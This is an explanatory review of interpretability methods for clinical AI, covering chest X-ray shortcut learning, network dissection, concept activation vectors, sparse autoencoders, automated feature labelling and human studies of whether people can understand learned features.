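# Human interpretability of learned features and explainability requirements for clinical AI

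## What it means to understand a learned feature or explain a prediction

Clinical AI is software that takes patient data, such as an X-ray, a blood result or a voice recording, and returns a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Much of the software that reads medical images uses deep neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on examples. Engineers choose the examples and the general shape of the network, but the network learns which patterns to use during training, and nobody has a list of those patterns when training finishes.

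Interpretability researchers try to find the patterns a model has learned and to work out how many of them people can understand. Regulators, legislators and courts ask what the makers and users of clinical AI must be able to explain. Both groups need to know what counts as understanding or explaining, but researchers have been slow to settle this. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that most work relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it".

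### From an X-ray to a score

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a fairly standard chest X-ray classifier, a 121-layer network, on images from the US National Institutes of Health. It scores 14 findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which collapses the lung).

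The X-ray enters as a grid of 320 by 320 grey values. A layer is one stage of arithmetic. It multiplies the numbers from earlier stages by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple function. Each layer holds many units, and each unit repeats one small calculation across the whole picture. The result is the unit's activation, a map of numbers that is high where the unit's pattern is present and low elsewhere. By the end of the last block of layers the X-ray has become 1,024 of these maps, each only 10 cells by 10. The network averages every map down to a single number and computes a score for each finding:

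score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

Here a₁ is the average activation of the first unit, w₁ is the weight that training gave that unit for this finding, and b is a constant. A final function converts the score to a probability, and the software flags the finding if the probability passes a threshold.

A learned feature is a pattern in the input that the network has learned to represent. It may correspond to one unit or to a direction across many units, which is a particular combination of their activations. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns, and researchers train second networks called sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns. A concept is a category that people already have a word or description for, such as "enlarged heart" or "chest drain". A relation is the way the network combines features. In the formula above, features are simply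 added together, but the earlier layers can combine them in more complex ways, so that one feature raises the score only when another is present.

Nothing in this procedure requires a feature to be medically meaningful. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presented a network of this design that outscored the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a reproduction of that network. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. The team labelled the test set for drains and measured the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a random patient with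 the condition above a random patient without it (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 hid the network's weaker performance on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. Newer networks may still have this problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 small classifiers to successive stages of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. From the thirteenth stage onwards, confidence differed between X-rays with and without a drain, which is consistent with a drain shortcut in the later layers. This is weaker evidence than the 2019 audit, because the AUC gap was small (0.840 against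 0.812) and three of the five "no drain" images that the team inspected did contain a drain.

### Three separate questions

Someone who calls a network understandable could mean any of the following:

1. A feature in it matches a concept that people already have.
2. People could learn to recognise the feature if someone showed it to them.
3. The account that someone gives of one particular prediction is true.

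Evidence for one of these kinds of understanding is weak evidence for the others, and none of them makes a feature a sound basis for diagnosis. In an experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model that handles both images and text classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts that mattered most to its answers was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Any doctor can name that feature, but it mostly indicates that another doctor already suspected the patient was ill.

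Matching a feature to a human concept is also difficult. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. For part of a network to represent that concept, he requires that the part activate on instances of the concept and that removing or altering the part remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction. A "drain unit" would therefore have to activate on chest drains, and deleting it would have to eliminate the increase that a drain causes in the pneumothorax score.

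Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts. He thinks they also learn many that people do not use, such as fine textures that reliably predict a class, and he leaves open whether people could understand these. He rejects the popular picture in which each concept has its own unit. Much of its support comes from network dissection, a method that compares the region where a unit is most active with regions that people have outlined and named. Even the best published examples overlapped by no more than 30%, and the method counted an overlap of 4% as a match. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers deleted matched units, performance on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. These results came from networks that classify everyday photographs, and they are evidence against single units representing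 concepts, but not against directions across many units doing so.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that researchers identify a feature's concept from a finite set of examples, which always fits more than one meaning. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Saying that a network has learned "airplane" therefore always involves human interpretation, whether the feature is a unit or a direction. Similarly, a unit that activates on every drain in a chest X-ray test set might represent drains, tubes of any kind, or thin bright lines. This ambiguity matters clinically only for images on which the interpretations predict different activations, and those images can be used to test them. For example, an X-ray with an ECG lead and no drain would help distinguish a unit that represents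 drains from one that represents thin bright lines. Räz suggests combining methods that can fail in different ways and building synthetic datasets in which the intermediate concepts are also labelled. He still thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts as well as lists of instances, citing cases such as a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars that appeared to use something like "airplane" for both.

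People may still be able to learn a feature that matches no existing concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to a superhuman level, for directions that explained its plans. They kept only directions that helped to teach another AI agent and carried information missing from records of human games, then used these to make puzzles. In one position, most strong players would capture with the rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters attempted such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards found more of its moves than before.

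The study had four participants, all among the best in the world at a game where anyone can check who won. It shows that some people can learn a concept that has no name, but it doesn't estimate how often a radiologist could learn an unfamiliar pattern in a scan. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn that researchers like finding human-looking things in networks, and that a familiar label encourages them to stop checking. Their example is a unit in a language model that tracked the emotional tone of text well enough for its discoverers to call it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, as a reminder that it overlaps with human sentiment but probably differs from it in ways nobody has yet mapped.

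### Plausible and faithful accounts

An explanation of a single prediction can be false even if every feature has a good name. It can also be true but useless to a clinician, who could not act on a statement like "Unit 412 supplied most of this score" even if it were accurate.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to present what a system does in terms a person can understand. It can be measured as how well a person understands what a model or one of its features responds to, judged by what the person can then do. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. Heat maps over an X-ray are the most common kind in imaging. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output,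 and plausible if it convinces people.

Their simplest example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans, and so can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how a model reached its prediction. Suppose such a generator, trained on thousands of radiologists' explanations, were paired with the pneumothorax classifier. Whenever the classifier flagged a pneumothorax, the generator would write that the edge of the lung is visible with no lung markings beyond it. A radiologist would find this convincing, but the generator would write the same sentence whether the classifier had used those signs or the chest drain. If the score came from the drain, the sentence would be false as an account of the prediction.

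Something similar may have happened in a figure from Rajpurkar and colleagues, which shows a patient with a pneumothorax and a chest tube. According to the caption, the model detected "the abnormal lung". A later audit of a copy of that network makes the tube an obvious alternative explanation, but neither the caption nor the audit establishes what drove the score for that image.

Experts cannot resolve these cases by judging whether an explanation seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They want models whose designers call them inherently interpretable to face the same tests as post hoc methods. They also think faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than by a strict yes-or-no standard. Every explanation simplifies,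 so it will fail on some input.

An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. In the network that Chapagai and colleagues studied, one type of heat map is an exact rearrangement of the score, because its values over the whole image add up to a total proportional to the score minus the constant b. A confident mistake therefore also rests on strong evidence somewhere in the image. The maps for false flags were usually about as well centred on the chest as those for correct flags.

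### How to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three levels, by how much of the real situation each one keeps.

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. The measure is whether they do the job better, for instance by catching more errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
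- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, which allows lay volunteers and larger samples. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score the explanation on a formal stand-in for understandability, such as how few features it uses.

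The methods get much cheaper from the top of this list to the bottom, but their results, taken alone, also become much less valuable. A formal score is informative only if earlier experiments with people have shown that it tracks understanding. Asking volunteers which explanation they prefer measures little besides plausibility. Forward simulation is more informative because it scores people's predictions of the model's output instead of their opinions, and a participant who can predict the model's mistakes has learned something about the model.

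Even the most realistic test does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights do not describe how the model works. A hospital might reasonably want such a system for that benefit, but it would not help anyone find out whether the model relies on chest drains.

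### Who needs an explanation in medicine

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and used it enough to trust it. They think explanation is needed when the formal problem leaves out something that matters. They mention a clinical system that optimises cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment. The pneumothorax classifier has the same defect, because it was trained to predict the label without the condition that patients had not yet been treated.

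Different people need different things explained. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that an explanation built for one role is useless in another, and *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences from a review of legal requirements: data science teams, the human operator, the people affected, and the regulator, judge or auditor. In medicine, it helps to split the last group.

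- Developers want to find faults and fix them. They have hours or days, they can read technical output, and they care about patterns across thousands of cases, such as a reliance on drains.
- Regulators have to decide whether a product is acceptable for a whole population. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) casts them as examiners who audit a system with an eye to the rights of the people it affects. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* gives them documentation and auditability to check, and leaves the fit with clinical reasoning to clinicians.
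- Clinicians have one patient and little time. They need to know whether to act on this output, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that they have to be able to discuss the decision with the patient afterwards.
- Patients, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, need explanations about health outcomes and what the result means for their treatment. How the algorithm works is of less use to them.
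- Courts arrive after something has gone wrong. They want to trace the cause of a particular harm and decide who is responsible for it.

The legal duties attached to some of these roles vary by country and type of product. Even apart from those duties, the needs of different roles conflict. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that physicians put contextual plausibility ahead of technical explanation. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* likewise found that clinicians preferred usable, context-sensitive output to full transparency about the algorithm, but cautioned that patients may need more than that. These preferences are sensible for busy clinicians. But a false explanation can be entirely plausible, and a court reconstructing a missed pneumothorax, or a developer trying to prevent the next one, needs an explanation that is faithful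 to how the model made its prediction.

Explanations in research have so far mainly served developers. In *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review of systems that infer illness from how people speak, every included study aimed its explanations at a highly technical audience.

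## Finding learned features and matching them to named concepts

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chest X-ray network has a feature for chest drains. The developer can collect images that contain drains and look for a unit or direction that responds to them. Network Dissection and concept activation vectors both work this way, but they can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Researchers instead use sparse autoencoders to extract the features a network has learned, and then try to name them. This can find features that nobody thought to look for, but it leaves the developer with thousands of unnamed features.

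Researchers developed these methods on everyday photographs and ordinary text, and found most of their faults there. They have since applied autoencoders to medical models.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as a possible detector for some concept and measured how good a detector it was. The method needs a trained network and a set of images with labelled concepts, mostly outlined pixel by pixel. The team's own set, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

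1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the pixels above that level. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Compare the unit's masks with the masks for each concept, adding up pixels over all the relevant images:

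IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

IoU stands for "intersection over union". It is 1 if the masks coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Each unit is labeled with the concept that gives it the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

This cut-off is low. If the unit's mask covers 200 pixels in a single image, the concept's mask covers 300, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/(200 + 300 − 60), or 0.14. That is more than three times the cut-off, although 70% of the unit's pixels lie outside the concept. An overlap of only 20 pixels would also pass (20/480 = 0.042), with 90% of the unit's pixels outside the concept.

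Some of this mismatch comes from coarse maps. In a network that reduces a 320-pixel X-ray to a 10 by 10 map, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so even a perfect drain detector could not trace a thin tube. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the cut-off changed how many units counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence of what a unit represents.

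The team also asked people to judge the labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. AlexNet is an early image network with five convolutional layers. The team first identified the units for which raters accepted a human-written description. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions.

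| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels improve towards the end of the network, where more units respond to objects and parts. But the percentages leave out units that people could not describe, which still make up about a quarter of the fifth layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks the results down by type of concept. Raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for texture units in the fifth layer, compared with 96% of the human labels. This would matter in medicine, since lung disease often appears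 as a change in texture. The method and people also sometimes disagreed about what the pattern was. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", the kind of ambiguity Räz described.

Matching single units to concepts makes sense only if units are more meaningful than other directions in the layer. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of the fifth layer with 256 random combinations of them, a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so single units are much easier to name than random directions. The rotation hardly affected accuracy, which was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it when Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of its units people can name.

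### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method finds directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts, and nobody has to outline the concepts in the images. The developer supplies a trained network, a set of images that show the concept, a set of random images, and images of the class to be explained. In one case, 30 images per concept were enough.

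The method first records the activations f(x) that each image x produces at some layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the concept images from the random ones using those activations. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and points to the side with the concept. The next step is to ask what happens to the class score if the activations move slightly in that direction. This is a directional derivative:

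S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for the class, and ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If S(x) is positive, a little more of the concept raises the score for that image. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this is true:

TCAV score = images with S(x) > 0 / all images of the class

If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 pneumothorax images, the TCAV score for that concept is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a concept that slightly raises the model's output for every image scores higher than one that strongly raises it for half of them. The score also depends on the layer. In a network like the chest X-ray classifier of Chapagai and colleagues, the last step only adds up weighted activations, so ∇h with respect to those activations is the same for every image and the TCAV score must be 0 or 1.

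Any set of images, even a random one, will produce some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a photograph classifier, this test removed "dotted", which had appeared to be an important concept for zebras.

They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely followed these results.

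The TCAV paper's medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's errors, as the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on these aneurysms for grade 1. This is a plausible explanation of the fault and a good example of how a developer could use TCAV. But it rests on one expert's view of one model, and the paper doesn't report a correction that would confirm the cause.

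### How the choice of images changes the answer

Both methods depend on a probe dataset, the labelled images that researchers use to look for concepts. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if the concept is missing from the dataset. If the dataset had no ECG leads, the methods could not identify a unit that detects them, and might label it "drain" if that was the closest match.

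The results also change with the probe images, even when the vocabulary is adequate. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one scene-recognition network with two probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, both part of Broden. They labelled 123 units with each dataset, and 60 received very different labels. One unit was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20K and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. The label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which is evidence against the possibility that these units are polysemantic.

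Concept activation vectors were no more consistent across datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts in both datasets. The classifiers used to compute them separated the concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Two hospitals that each built a "drain" vector from their own X-rays might therefore get nearly unrelated directions, even if both vectors picked out drains reliably. The paper recommends using probe images that resemble the network's training data, which in medicine usually means paying experts to label clinical images.

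Another problem is harder to fix. An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers assumes that the network recognises these first and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's features and found that concepts were usually harder to recognise than the classes they were supposed to explain. Median average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. Every concept in the explanation of "bathroom" was harder to recognise than a bathroom. Similarly, a retina network might grade whole images well but be unable to detect individual microaneurysms reliably. An explanation based on microaneurysms would then probably be wrong, even if it seemed sensible to an ophthalmologist.

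### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A method that starts from the network doesn't need a probe dataset of named concepts, but it has to deal with polysemantic units. One explanation for these units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

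This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so an active feature makes each neighbour appear about a third as active. The network can filter this out if features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with many dimensions has room for far more features than units. Each unit then takes part in many features, and a single label for it will be misleading. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

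A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations h of one layer and learns to rebuild them from a small number of entries in a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

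The list z gives the activity of each dictionary entry. The function σ removes negative values, and each column of W_dec is the direction for one entry. The first part of the loss penalises the difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part, weighted by α, penalises having too much active at once, for example by adding up all the entries in z. A popular alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. In their main experiments on the language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 entries with k = 64, so at most 0.4% of the dictionary was active at any time.

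The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so researchers have to check separately whether the network uses the features and whether people can understand them. In an encouraging early result, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that dictionary features scored higher on automatic measures of interpretability than features from comparable methods. It also described an ambitious hope in the field that a complete list of a model's features could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour.

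One obstacle to matching features with named concepts is that a general feature may not activate on examples covered by a more specific one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case where a dictionary has a general feature for words starting with L and a specific feature for "lion". The general feature may then fail to activate on "lion". By analogy, a "tube" feature in an X-ray model might be inactive on chest drains because a separate "drain" feature covers them. A developer who saw the inactive "tube" feature could wrongly conclude that the model had not detected a tube.

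### Labels written by language models

According to *DECODE* (2026), dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, which is too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore use a language model to name the features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) credits the approach to Bills and colleagues, who first used it on single neurons in 2023.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 short passages with the activating words marked and asked it to describe the feature. One feature was active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the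 description was roughly "words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal". They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

Labels based on the passages where a feature is most active are precise but miss what the feature responds to more weakly, while labels based on passages spread evenly over all activation levels can be too vague. Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that led the model to produce words about reputation, but they could not simply describe the text that activated it.

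A third step scores the label by giving it to another language model, which has to predict the feature's behaviour on new text. There are several versions of this test:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it says whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places.

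These are forward simulation tests with a language model in place of the human participant. A good score means that the label carries information about when the feature is active, but not that a doctor, or anyone else, could use the label equally well.

The scores are fragile. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features after changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, where values below 0.5 are poor. When only the random choice of example passages changed, reliability was about zero for simulation and no higher than 0.18 for detection. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was much more reliable when a different language model wrote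 the labels (0.75 and 0.85 for the two models tested). Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when the label was only paraphrased.

Average scores barely moved in most of these comparisons, so a team that reported only averages would not notice the problem. Averages are less useful for clinical purposes because a developer who wants to know whether a particular feature represents drains needs a reliable score for that feature.

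Bad labels also cause problems later, when researchers treat them as correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 of a language model's explanations of its features that an automatic judge had scored at zero. Human reviewers attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor reference labels and 27% to mistakes by the model. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its reference label described it as technical terms related to computing. Because these were the worst-scoring cases, the figures don't show how common bad labels are in general.

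As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for the resulting features could still get high detection scores. A feature can respond to a particular word just because the word is in the input, and a label will then describe the feature accurately without revealing anything the network learned.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

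If autoencoders recovered the features that a model really has, training them from different random starting weights should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and the decoder both matched it to the same counterpart in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of features for Pythia, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in no other run.

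Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features also scored very well, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Each run therefore misses some features that people could understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that people should not treat it as the list of features the model actually uses.

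In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues found more in common between runs, though with a looser test than Paulo and Belrose used. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, comparing only the decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and affected the model's predictions much less when removed. As a group, they occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run, so the runs seem to have found much of the same structure but divided it up differently.

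This makes the instability less alarming for someone who wants to know what drives most of a model's output. It is less reassuring in medicine, where a feature that is active on one X-ray in a thousand can have little effect on average performance but still determine the result for that patient.

More training data makes features more stable, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on the language model Gemma 2 with a run on 500 million tokens. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched features of the larger run, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a feature would reappear after retraining. In Gerasimov and colleagues'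 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Feature stability also depends on the sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. In the same paper, six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable with an AUC of 0.87, so developers may not need to train many dictionaries to find out which features to distrust. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling the features from several runs and building a new dictionary from those that recur. In their tests, this improved stability without worsening reconstruction.

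It is useful to check both whether features are stable and whether their labels are good, because each check catches failures that the other misses. For the GPT-2 with random weights, the labels looked fine but the share of stable features collapsed. A feature could also reappear in every run under the same wrong name, so stability doesn't show that a label is correct.

### Concepts that a network represents but does not use

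Even a stable feature with an accurate label may play no part in the prediction. A linear classifier can often detect a concept in a network's activations whether or not later layers use it. TCAV is meant to address this by measuring how the class score changes as activations move in the concept's direction, but a correlation in the example images can still make its results misleading.

Suppose a layer has just two activations. The first, a₁, tracks chest drains, though imperfectly. The second, a₂, tracks the visible edge of a collapsed lung. The pneumothorax score depends only on a₂, so ∇h is (0, 1) and the network ignores drains. Most X-rays with a drain also show a pneumothorax, so a classifier that separates them from random X-rays will probably use both activations. Say it finds v = (0.8, 0.6). Then:

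S(x) = 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

This is positive for every image, so the TCAV score for drains is 1 although drains have no effect. Repeating the test with new random images won't help, because the drain images contain the same correlation every time. It is better to compare pneumothoraces with and without drains. Kim and colleagues' relative TCAV allows this by contrasting two related concepts directly.

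Directly changing a feature and watching the output is stronger evidence, but it has problems of its own. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and point out that an autoencoder never rebuilds activations perfectly. If researchers change a feature and feed the rebuilt activations back into the model, part of any change in the output comes from what the autoencoder failed to capture. The fix is to add only the intended change to the original activations:

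h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list of features. But the edit can still create an effect that normal operation lacks. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from one to the other and changed the answer by a route the model didn't otherwise use. The opposite error is also possible: if a network has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature that it really does use may change nothing.

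Lamsiyah and colleagues also found that autoencoders do not always beat simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. In one benchmark on controlling the language a model writes in, a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the autoencoder version, though the two used different layers. A developer worried about drains should probably start with labelled examples of them. An autoencoder is more useful for finding a shortcut nobody suspected.

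Lamsiyah and colleagues want claims that a network uses a feature to be supported by evidence from inputs that differ only in the concept, edits that control for reconstruction error, and tests of other possible routes. For the drain feature, this would mean taking X-rays that are identical except for the drain, checking that the feature changes between them, and checking that changing the feature alone shifts the pneumothorax score by a similar amount.

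## Testing whether people understand a feature

People may fail to recognise a feature even when it is stable, accurately labelled and important to a network's output. To test this, researchers show people examples of inputs that a feature responds to and ask them to predict its response to a new one. Most of these experiments have used networks trained on everyday photographs.

### Choosing between two images

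Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a forced-choice task that several later studies adopted. For one unit, it works as follows:

1. The researchers rank a large set of photographs by how strongly each one activates the unit.
2. The participant sees nine reference images that activate it strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
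3. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly and says how confident they are.

A participant who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. If the unit detected chest drains, the strong examples would all contain drains, and a participant could pick the new X-ray with a drain without knowing what the tube is called. The task can therefore test whether people understand features that have no name.

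The units came from Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time, but were close to chance without reference images. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw a single strong example and no weak ones, they still chose correctly 73% of the time.

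These figures are close to an upper bound because the team chose the most extreme images it could find. When the team examined the difficult units one by one, it often could not explain how participants had found the right answer.

### Synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues set out to test synthetic images and included photographs only as a baseline. To make a synthetic image for a unit, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. This method, known as feature visualisation, is appealing because a synthetic image might isolate the feature the unit responds to. The photographs that most strongly activate a feather unit, for example, will mostly show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky.

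Participants who saw synthetic reference images scored 82%, ten points below those who saw photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds slower when they answered correctly.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then tried a task that should have favoured synthetic images. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, and covered a different part of each with a square in the average colour of the area it hid. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knew, for example, that the unit responds to feathers and not beaks should do well. Participants scored about 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% with no reference images, so none of the references helped much.

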